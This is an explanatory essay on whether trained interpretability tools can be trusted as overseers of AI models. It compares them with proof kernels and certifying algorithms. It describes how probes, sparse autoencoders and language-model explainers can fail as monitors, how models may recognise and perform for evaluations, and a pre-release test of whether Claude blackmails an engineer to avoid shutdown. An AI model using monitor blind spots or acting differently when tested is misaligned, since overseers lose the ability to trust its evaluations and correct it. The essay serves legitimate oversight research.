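# Can Trained Interpretability Tools Be Trusted as Non-Agentic Overseers of AI?

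## What are trained interpretability tools, and why does it matter whether they can be trusted?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Many of its tools are themselves built with machine learning. Examples include a small classifier trained to detect a single property, such as deception, and a language model that writes descriptions of another model's internal state. A *trained instrument* is any interpretability tool that learned its parameters from data or whose output is written by an AI model. The model it is used to examine is the *target model*. AI developers use trained instruments to audit models before release and to monitor them while they run, so a false reading can lead people to release a model, or keep it running, when they should not.

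### The oversight regress

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes oversight as auditing a model for worrying tendencies before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A person can do much of this unaided for a weak system by reading what it writes and looking at what it did. That gets harder as systems improve. An agent working on a long software task leaves behind more than anyone will read, and the reader may be unable to tell a good solution from a subtly bad one. More of a model's reasoning may also come to happen without appearing in its text, which is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems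 without writing out the steps.

Overseers therefore use AI to help monitor AI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that the monitor is typically another frontier agent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers between the company's agents and the people who respond to incidents: small classifiers that read the model's internals, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI separately checks whether these layers work, using tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the monitors.

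Using one tool to check another starts a regress. Suppose an engineer uses tool A to read a model's internals and find out whether its good conduct in a safety test was genuine. A may be wrong, so the engineer needs grounds for believing it. If those grounds are tool B, say a language model that grades A's output, then B needs checking too. Adding a tool C only lengthens the chain, and using B and C to check each other will miss any error they share. The chain has to end at something the engineer can trust on other grounds, for instance because it is small enough to inspect completely. For mathematicians who use proof assistants, that end point is the proof kernel, the small program that alone decides whether a proof passes.

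A long chain of checks is fine as long as each check is easier to verify than the thing it checks. Replacing a question about a huge model with one about a short program is progress, but replacing it with one about a second huge model may not be. In the comments on the forum post *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, one participant asks about scheming, where an AI hides its aims from its supervisors. The reply is that if the supervised model is the one scheming, a sufficiently powerful overseer can hopefully catch it. It may, but detection then depends entirely on the overseer, and a more powerful overseer is usually harder to check.

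### What the instruments read

A language model splits text into words and parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers based on the surrounding text. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a prediction of what comes next. An *activation* is the list of numbers, often thousands long, that a model holds at one layer while processing one piece of text. Each new text produces new activations, but the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same.

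Anything the model infers about a text, such as the writer's likely occupation, has to be somewhere in these numbers to affect the answer. But nobody assigned meanings to the entries, so someone who prints out an activation sees only several thousand decimals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a network as having learned an algorithm that transforms activations step by step into an output, and people have to reconstruct the algorithm afterwards.

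Overseers would like to use a model's activations to learn, for example, whether it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulation that Anthropic runs before releasing a version of its model Claude. Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and also comes across compromising information about that engineer. The test is whether Claude resorts to blackmail. A refusal is much less reassuring if Claude recognised the test than if it believed the situation was real. Sometimes Claude writes in its reasoning that the scenario looks staged. When it doesn't, it may have no such suspicion, or the suspicion may be present only in its activations. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test *evaluation awareness*, and call it unverbalised when it is present in the activations but not in what the model writes.

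The worry extends well beyond blackmail scenarios. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) objects that AI oversight depends on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test". It is less clear how much merely recognizing a test matters. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found no significant change in agents' performance when they were told only that they were being evaluated, but performance did change when they were also told what the evaluation was for, whether or not the stated purpose was correct. A reliable reading of whether a model believes it is being tested would therefore help someone interpret a test result, but would not by itself settle whether the result is worthless.

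"Believes" is a loose word here. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, but add that a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable, so no one can check a reading against them.

### Four kinds of instrument

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a property. To build one for evaluation awareness, researchers gather prompts from tests and from ordinary use, run both through the target model and record the activations. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses one of the simplest kinds of probe, which takes the average difference between the two groups and scores a new activation by how far it points in that direction. A probe's results depend heavily on the examples used to train it. *Probing and Steering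 Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses examples that contrast textbook reasoning questions with requests from real users, as well as direct questions about being evaluated, some of which an AI model helped to write.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained, without labelled examples, to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each entry a *feature*. A person or a language model labels each feature in words, usually after looking at the text snippets that activate it most strongly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes this procedure as standard. In the blackmail test, an overseer could look for a feature with a label like "artificial scenario" and check whether it is active while Claude reads the story.

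A *transcoder* is also a sparse network, but it learns to reproduce a model component's output from that component's input. Because it approximates a step of the computation instead of describing the model's state at one point, as an SAE does, researchers can use it to trace how features at one stage produce features at the next. For example, they could investigate whether an "artificial scenario" feature contributes to Claude's refusal or is just active at the same time.

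In an *automated explanation pipeline*, language models describe a target model's internals and often score the descriptions. Some pipelines label SAE features. A newer kind, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), consists of two language models trained together. The first turns an activation into text, and the second reconstructs the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. In runs of the blackmail test where Claude had voiced no suspicion, Anthropic obtained NLA explanations with sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

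These tools differ greatly in size. The simple probe is a single list of numbers, while both halves of an NLA start out as copies of the target model. Anyone trying to understand why an NLA produced a given sentence therefore faces much the same difficulty that led them to use a tool on the target model.

### Two senses of "trusted"

Computer security engineers call a component trusted when the security of the whole system depends on it, however well or badly anyone has tested it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes misuse-detection systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen traffic first and pass suspicious cases to a language model. If the probe misses a dangerous request, the language model never reviews it. The probe therefore belongs to the *trusted core*, the part of a system that must be correct for the system's guarantee to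 hold, whatever the other parts do.

In the other sense, a trusted tool is one that deserves reliance because there are good grounds for thinking it will be right when it matters. People rely on some tools without such grounds, and a tool may deserve reliance even if nobody relies on it. Confusing the two senses makes it easy to mistake "this system uses a trusted monitor" for a finding that the monitor deserves reliance.

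The distinction also shows that engineers can make a system safer either by improving the grounds for relying on an instrument or by making less depend on it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with responses left in the original language. Once they had found the data, their finding no longer depended on the NLA, and if the explanation had been wrong, they would only have searched in vain.

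Researchers have no such file against which to check readings of evaluation awareness. They can construct inputs that a model is more or less likely to take for a test and see whether the readings vary as expected, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do. This is real but indirect evidence, because a tool that responded only to the test-like appearance of the text, and not to anything that could be called a belief, might show the same pattern. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about probes, since test questions tend to look different from what users type.

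### Three questions about an instrument

Whether a trained instrument deserves reliance as an overseer is really several questions:

1. Is the instrument non-agentic? That is, does it only map an input to an output, without pursuing goals or choosing actions?
2. Is it accurate?
3. Can something simpler than the instrument check its accuracy?

People want non-agentic overseers because an overseer with goals might have reasons to mislead, or to side with the system it watches. Being non-agentic removes only that danger. An overseer without goals can still be wrong, just as a badly calibrated thermometer can. For an explanation, accuracy largely means *faithfulness*, or how closely the explanation matches what the target model computes. An explanation can be fluent and plausible without being faithful.

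Whether an NLA is accurate is also separate from whether people can check its accuracy. An NLA might always be right about evaluation awareness while its users had no way to find out. They would find it hard to tell apart from an NLA that was right most of the time but failed on exactly the model they had most reason to worry about. The regress stops only if people can check the NLA's accuracy.

### Design and training outcome

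Sharkey and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are learned rather than designed. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The same holds for trained instruments. Some of an instrument's properties, however, follow from how it is built. A simple probe can only return a score. The second half of an NLA has access only to the text, not to the activation it has to rebuild. Anyone can confirm these properties by reading the code, and they hold for every input and after retraining.

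Other properties depend on how training turned out. These include most of what an overseer cares about, such as whether the probe's direction tracks a suspicion of being tested, whether the SAE feature matches its label, and whether the NLA's text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their training process "does not explicitly incentivize" explanations to be interpretable or faithful. They report that the explanations still grow more informative as training goes on, which is encouraging, but they could learn this only by measuring it.

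The gap exists because training needs a score, and overseers usually want a property that nobody can score. As Anthropic explains for NLAs, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly check whether an explanation of it is accurate. A second model therefore tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation, and the explanation counts as good if the *reconstruction error*, the difference between the real and rebuilt activations, is small. Similarly, training rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations, a transcoder for imitating a component, and a probe for agreeing with the labels on its examples. In each case, the builders hope that a tool that scores well will also have the property overseers want.

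Trust of this second kind has some value. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug because it did well in trials, even though no one fully understands how it works. But trial evidence covers only the conditions tested, and for an interpretability tool those conditions include the model being interpreted. UK AISI lists "human-interpretable internal representations" among the properties of today's AI systems that oversight relies on and that may not last. If a later model lacked them, an SAE trained on it would still return features, and a language model would still label them.

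## Why can a proof kernel be trusted when the program that finds the proof is not?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments in complete detail. A formal proof includes every small step, most of which published proofs leave out. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite.

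Checking a proof is a simpler task than finding one. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, but a program can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. In one simple form, a formal proof is a list in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few rules. For example, if the list already contains "A" and "if A then B", the next line may be "B". A program can check that step by comparing patterns, without any insight. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, N. G. de Bruijn, who founded the field, compared a theorem prover to a professor and a checker to a student. The professor does the harder work but can choose the topics, while the student has to follow whatever is presented.

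The producer of a proof can therefore be anything, including a neural network. A language model writes a script in Lean's language, Lean expands the script into a low-level proof, and the kernel checks each step of that proof. The kernel accepts a step if it is valid and rejects it otherwise, whether the model derived the step or guessed it.

### The LCF design and the de Bruijn criterion

LCF began as a proof checker that Robin Milner developed at Stanford in 1972. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, stored proofs filled the computer's memory, and users could not easily add to the checker's fixed set of proof commands. Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, kept theorems but discarded their proofs. That is safe only if nothing except a proof can create a theorem. Milner enforced this using types, the categories into which programming languages sort values, such as numbers and text. He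 made "theorem" a type whose only ready-made values were axioms and whose only operations were the rules of inference.

Users could then write search procedures of any complexity, which Milner called tactics. A tactic can build a theorem only with the rules, so a buggy tactic may fail, run for ever or prove something useless, but it cannot return a falsehood as a theorem. According to the preface to the 1979 book on the system, every value of the theorem type must be a theorem, "whatever complex procedures are defined" (quoted in Paulson (2012), *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*).

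De Bruijn kept the whole proof so that a separate program could check it. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small independent program can check its proofs. The proof may be megabytes long, but the checker stays small because the logic has few rules. In *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, Barendregt (2007) wants the checker to be small enough for a person to verify its code by hand, and says this is how to stop an infinite regress of tools checking tools. A checker this small is feasible because a logician can write the foundational systems of mathematics from memory in a couple of pages.

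The two designs require a sceptic to trust slightly different things. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, points out that an LCF system leaves nothing to check afterwards, so the sceptic has to trust its kernel. If the proof is stored, sceptics can write their own checker and trust only that and the logic. Storing proofs takes memory, and Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that it is worthwhile. He knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed.

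In both designs, though, the trusted part stays the same size when someone invents a cleverer search method. Barendregt gives an example of what can happen when the trusted part grows. The developers of a control system for driverless metro trains in Paris had to prove about 25,000 propositions, and they added rules of derivation to make their prover more powerful. When they took no special care, between 2% and 5% of the added rules were flawed and led to incorrect statements.

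### Certificates outside logic

The same division of work is possible for ordinary computation. In 1991 the developers of LEDA, a library of algorithms, added a program to test whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. The algorithm was well known to be correct, and the developers had tried their program on a few graphs. Two years later a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a planar drawing of it. The bug took days to find (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, *Certifying Algorithms*, 2010).

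The developers concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way users can easily check. When the answer is yes, their revised test outputs a planar embedding. When the answer is no, it outputs one of two small patterns that cannot occur in a planar graph. McConnell and colleagues call a program that produces a certificate with each answer a *certifying algorithm*. A separate checker takes the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves the answer correct for that input. Ordinary testing covers only inputs whose answers we already know. Formally verifying the program would cover every input, but strictly speaking it would also require verifying the compiler, the operating system and the processor. A certificate covers only the answer the user is about to rely on.

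Suppose a program outputs 23 as the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299, and supplies the identity 4 × 299 − 3 × 391 = 23. The user has three things to check:

- 391 ÷ 23 = 17, with no remainder.
- 299 ÷ 23 = 13, with no remainder.
- 4 × 299 − 3 × 391 = 1196 − 1173 = 23.

The two divisions show that 23 is a common divisor of 391 and 299. It is also the largest. Any number *d* that divides both 391 and 299 also divides 4 × 299 and 3 × 391, so it divides their difference, which is 23. Therefore *d* cannot be greater than 23.

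Both parts of the check are necessary. The number 1 divides both 391 and 299 but is not their greatest common divisor. Someone who wanted to pass it off as the answer would need whole numbers *x* and *y* for which 391*x* + 299*y* = 1, and none exist, because the left side is always a multiple of 23. The number 92 satisfies an identity of the right form, since 391 − 299 = 92, but it does not divide 391.

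The program probably found its identity with the extended Euclidean algorithm. Dividing 391 by 299 leaves a remainder of 92, dividing 299 by 92 leaves 23, and working backwards gives the multipliers 4 and −3. But these multipliers would be just as good if a neural network had guessed them or an adversary's program had produced them. Mehlhorn notes in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms* that a developer may even keep the program secret and publish only the checker.

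Rejection is weaker evidence than acceptance, because it shows only that the user still lacks a proof. If the program had output 23 with the multipliers 5 and −3, the checker would have rejected the result even though 23 is correct, because 5 × 299 − 3 × 391 = 322.

### Four conditions for trusting a result without its producer

The gcd program and the proof assistant have the same four features, and without any one of them the user would be back to trusting the producer:

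1. The producer states its claim exactly.
2. A certificate comes with the claim.
3. The check is simpler than the producer and independent of it.
4. Acceptance implies the claim.

An exact claim ensures that everyone who checks it is checking the same thing. Without a certificate, the user must either repeat the search or trust its result. Without the third condition, the checker might itself need checking, or might miss an error it shares with the producer. The fourth condition distinguishes a proof from a good track record, as in the gcd check, which no wrong answer can pass.

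McConnell and colleagues stress that the checker must be simple and that users must also be able to understand easily why the certificate proves the answer. Users do not need to know why a certificate always exists, which is often harder to prove. For a proof kernel, the certificate is the formal proof, which establishes the theorem if the logic is sound. An LCF kernel checks each proof step as it is made and does not store the proof.

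McConnell and colleagues also prove that any deterministic program has a version that is certifying in a weak sense and not much slower. But their construction assumes a formal proof that the program is correct. Nobody has such a proof for a neural network trained to detect deception in another model, or even an exact statement of what to prove.

### An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis

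AI now produces formal proofs on such a scale that only machines can check them. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people roughly 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's system wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he made it with Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

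They got there through software checks rather than by reading it. They started from Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and put it in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code was exactly this statement. This precaution matters because a familiar name could hide an altered definition in a library of that size. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers examined an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

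Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and a checker named con-leche processed it in three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads. Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron could not process the proof because they did not support one construction in it. Sutherland rightly records this as "not a rejection".

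Claude had also written con-leche, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Con-leche comes with its own certificate, a formal proof that it is consistent, which Lean's official kernel has checked. This addresses the concern that having Claude on both sides of the check violates the third condition. The official kernel also accepted the Riemann proof, as did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that several checkers are used in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others.

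No one had to decide whether Claude was reliable or well-meaning. Torres notes that the checks do not explain the proof, so mathematicians can know that the hypothesis is true long before they understand why.

### What acceptance leaves open

A kernel is still software running on a machine. De Bruijn saw no prospect of an absolute guarantee, since the compiler, the operating system and the hardware could all be at fault, and he thought it too much to ask that a checker justify itself. If a checker's results are in doubt, its own verification of itself should not remove that doubt. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda by exploiting a different bug in each.

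Lean's developers have since added two proof checkers, con-leche and con-ron, to its standard release. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that con-leche's proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker. The proof still depends on set theory being consistent, and it does not cover the compiler or supporting software used to run con-leche. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche into Rust, so it relies on a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bugs.

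The other gap is between the formal statement and what people meant by it, and no kernel can close it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Writing this in Lean for all "natural numbers" makes it false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. This mistake would be noticed because no proof of the statement could pass, but a statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because its proof will pass.

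The formal theorem may also differ from the intended one. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. Working out what a formal statement means can also take a lot of work. The formal classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the exceptional "sporadic" groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it.

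Mathematicians at least usually start with an informal statement they agree on. Barendregt distinguishes between the behaviour people want from a product, which belongs to the real world, and the specification, which is a formula. A proof can show that a design satisfies the formula, but people have to judge whether the formula captures the behaviour. Paulson considers this a major concern whenever someone formalises a real-world problem, and complains that computer security researchers have often modelled their systems in dubious ways that favour the result they want. Formal proofs about neural networks have the same limit. Before a kernel could check the claim that a model suspects it is being tested, someone would have to define "suspects" as a condition on the model's numbers and convince others that this was the condition they cared about.

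## Which properties of a trained instrument are fixed by its design?

Every trained instrument has an exact formula, even though nobody can state exactly what it means for a probe, for example, to detect deception. A property of the instrument is fixed by its design if it holds for all possible values of the formula's parameters, and depends on how training turned out if it holds for only some of them.

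### A linear probe

The simplest probe for deception, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses as a baseline, is a logistic regression:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is an activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. Training sets *w* and *b*. The product *w* · *h* multiplies each entry of *h* by the matching weight and adds up the results. The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, and users read *p* as the probability of deception.

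Suppose an activation has only three entries, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), and training has produced *w* = (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* = 0.5. The weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, adding *b* gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73.

Some properties of this calculation hold for any *w* and *b*. The same activation always gets the same score. The formula has no memory, so nothing carries over from one input to the next. The output is one number, so the probe cannot send a message or run a program. It also cannot plan, because planning requires comparing options and a single weighted sum produces none.

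The design also guarantees a weakness. In the example, the activation (4, −1, 1.5) also scores 0.73, because the effects of the increases in its first and third entries cancel out. With 4,000 entries, an activation can change in 3,999 independent ways that leave the score unchanged. If the target model represents some kinds of deception only through such changes, the probe will miss them.

The link between *w* and deception comes from the labels on the training examples, not from the equation. If the researchers had labelled the same texts by whether they were in French, the same equation would have produced a French detector with the same guarantees. And if the deceptive examples happened to be longer than the honest ones, *w* might track length.

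The guarantees also cover less than they may seem to, because nearly all the computation behind a linear probe's score takes place in the target model. The probe is a simple function of the activation, but the model computes that activation from the text, using all its layers up to that point.

Not every probe is linear. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares probes of increasing size. One is a two-layer network with 256 units in its hidden layer. The largest is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, that combines activations from six layers and many positions in the text. It still returns one score and keeps nothing between inputs. But unlike a linear probe, it has no one-line formula that shows a reader what it might compute to reach that score.

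### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has two steps. The encoder calculates a strength *f*ᵢ for each feature *i* in the dictionary, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained on a one-layer language model, the equations are:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · (*x* − *c*) + *a*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

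The activation is *x* and the rebuilt version is *x̂*. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active at some positive strength. Each line of the encoder is in effect a linear probe with a different last step. The decoder then adds up the features' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength. Training sets *e*, *d*, *a* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

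averaged over many activations, which numbered 8 billion in this case. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to have many features active, and the researchers choose λ to balance the two.

Suppose an activation has two entries, *x* = (3, 1), and *c* is zero. Two features are active, one with direction (1, 0) at strength 2 and one with direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 1. The rebuilt activation is (2.6, 0.8), which misses *x* by (0.4, 0.2), so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.30 and the loss is 0.50.

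Like a probe, an SAE is by design a fixed function with no memory and no actions, and its two steps leave no room for planning. A probe's output does not show how far off it is, but with an SAE the user can compute the reconstruction error exactly for every new input, without labels or any trust in the training.

But the error can be large even when it is exact. A dictionary of random directions, for example, would also split each activation exactly into a rebuilt part and a large error. Sparsity is also only a tendency, because the penalty applies during training and an unusual input may activate far more features than a typical one.

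The labels do not appear in the equations. Swapping the labels "deception" and "French cooking" would leave every strength and every error unchanged, so a low error cannot show that the labels are right. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also looked for a single number to measure whether the SAE was working, like the test scores used in most machine learning, but did not find a satisfactory one.

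They used such a simple encoder to reduce the chance of recovering features that the network itself could not use. Other methods search for a good combination of features separately for each activation. Finding the best combination is so hard in general that no known method does it efficiently. A network certainly does not solve that problem internally, so a method that came close might recover such features. An SAE resembles the network's own layers and should have roughly the same ability to pick features out. Limiting an instrument's computation therefore rules out planning and also gives the instrument less opportunity to find things that play no part in the target model.

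### Transcoders

Each layer of a language model contains one part that moves information between positions in the text and another, the MLP, that processes each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train transcoders to imitate the MLP by minimising

‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

where *x* is now the MLP's input, TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output and the *z*ᵢ are its feature strengths. The encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, apart from small details such as whether *c* is subtracted first. What changes is the target. Put *x* in place of MLP(*x*) and the result is an SAE's loss.

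This change gives users a new guarantee about how features connect. Suppose feature *i* in an earlier transcoder contributes directly to feature *j* in a later one, at the same position. The size of the contribution is

*z*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)

The first factor, feature *i*'s strength, depends on the text, but the second depends only on the transcoders' parameters, so researchers can calculate it once for all texts. If the second factor is 0.5, feature *i* contributes 2 when its strength is 4 and nothing when it is inactive. With SAEs, the path from one feature to the other runs through the MLP, and the strength of the connection varies with the input.

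The same method works for words. Without looking at any example texts, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which pieces of words most strongly drive one feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames. The parameters determine the list, but the label is a debatable judgement, since "-oglu" is a Turkish ending and "-chenko" a Ukrainian one.

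All these connections are facts about the transcoder. They are facts about the target model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the model's steps as well as its outputs, since two systems can produce similar outputs by different steps. Researchers can even make the outputs match perfectly. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes cross-layer transcoders, which predict the output of the MLP at their own layer and at all later ones. To study one prompt, researchers replace the model's MLP outputs with these predictions and add back the reconstruction error. The combined system then gives the original outputs by construction, however poor the features are.

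### Language models and research agents as instruments

The next step up in complexity is large, because both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The half that writes the explanation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes up to about 500 tokens (words or word pieces). The other half keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Activation oracles, a related design, are language models trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). In one demonstration, the target had learned to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game.

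Some guarantees survive training. Each run starts from a fresh prompt, so an NLA carries nothing over from one activation to the next, and its only output is text. The user can compute the exact reconstruction error for each explanation. The length limit also stops the verbaliser from copying out all of a longer text the target was reading, which would otherwise be an easy way to get a good reconstruction.

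Other properties disappear. The verbaliser picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same activation can yield different explanations. It also takes each token it writes as further input, which gives it a working memory for the length of the explanation. The design does not ensure that the text is true. In an experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA started from implausible text reached nearly the usual reconstruction accuracy, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

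Extra computation also makes it harder to tell where an answer came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box and warn that it could infer things the activation doesn't encode. They think simple linear operations have less capacity to invent things. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer the question from that text. Its answer could be correct without revealing anything about the target that a person reading the same text would have missed.

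Research agents that use other instruments as tools are at the far end. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave a language model a database of 26 million activations, each with the text it came from. Given an unexplained activation, their agent, HARP, looks up similar ones and forms a hypothesis, such as that they all concern music. It averages some of the similar activations to get a direction for music, subtracts that direction from the original activation and searches again to see what else is there. It stores intermediate results and can go back and rebuild a concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an auditing agent with more freedom, which questions the target model, uses SAEs and NLAs and decides when to submit its report.

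| Instrument | What design fixes | What training decides | Does "non-agentic" still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weighted sum and one score, with no memory or actions | What the direction *w* tracks | Yes |
| SAE | Two steps of arithmetic and an exact reconstruction error | Which features exist, how many are active and whether their labels fit | Yes for the arithmetic, but a language model often writes the labels |
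| Transcoder | The same, plus connections between features that depend only on the parameters | Whether it imitates the component by similar steps | Yes, with the same exception |
| Language-model describer | Text as the only output, and no memory between separate runs | Whether the text is readable and true, and whether the model plans or pursues goals while writing it | Only in that it takes no outside actions |
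| Tool-using research agent | The set of available tools | Which tools it uses, which hypotheses it tests and when it stops | No |

### Is a tool safer than an agent?

The hope that an overseer without goals will be safer goes back to an older argument about AI in general. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. He argues that both first calculate which action would do best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and does nothing further if the user dislikes it. In his view, a tool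 may misinterpret a question, but there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone, and describing it as wanting something is "a category error".

This fits a linear probe even better than it fits Google Maps, because a probe does not compare alternatives. Engineers can connect a probe to an action, for instance by blocking every request that scores above 0.9, but then the action follows from a rule the engineers wrote.

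This argument fits an NLA less well, because it depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from what happens next, so that they can replace "carry it out" with "explain it". No programmer wrote the verbaliser's calculation, and no line in the code separates finding out what an activation means from describing it. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to advanced AI might rule out a tool mode, such as a black-box emulation of a human mind.

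*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, objected to the step in which a tool AI explains its recommendations. When a chess computer recommends a move, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions, so something has to choose what to tell the user. If the designers make it choose whatever most improves the user's understanding, they have built a system that models its user and selects words for their effect. A probe avoids this problem because its report is a single number. An NLA does select words for their effect, but its training rewards their effect on the other half's reconstruction. The design therefore provides no direct reward for persuading a human reader. This is an advantage, but it does not show that the explanations are honest.

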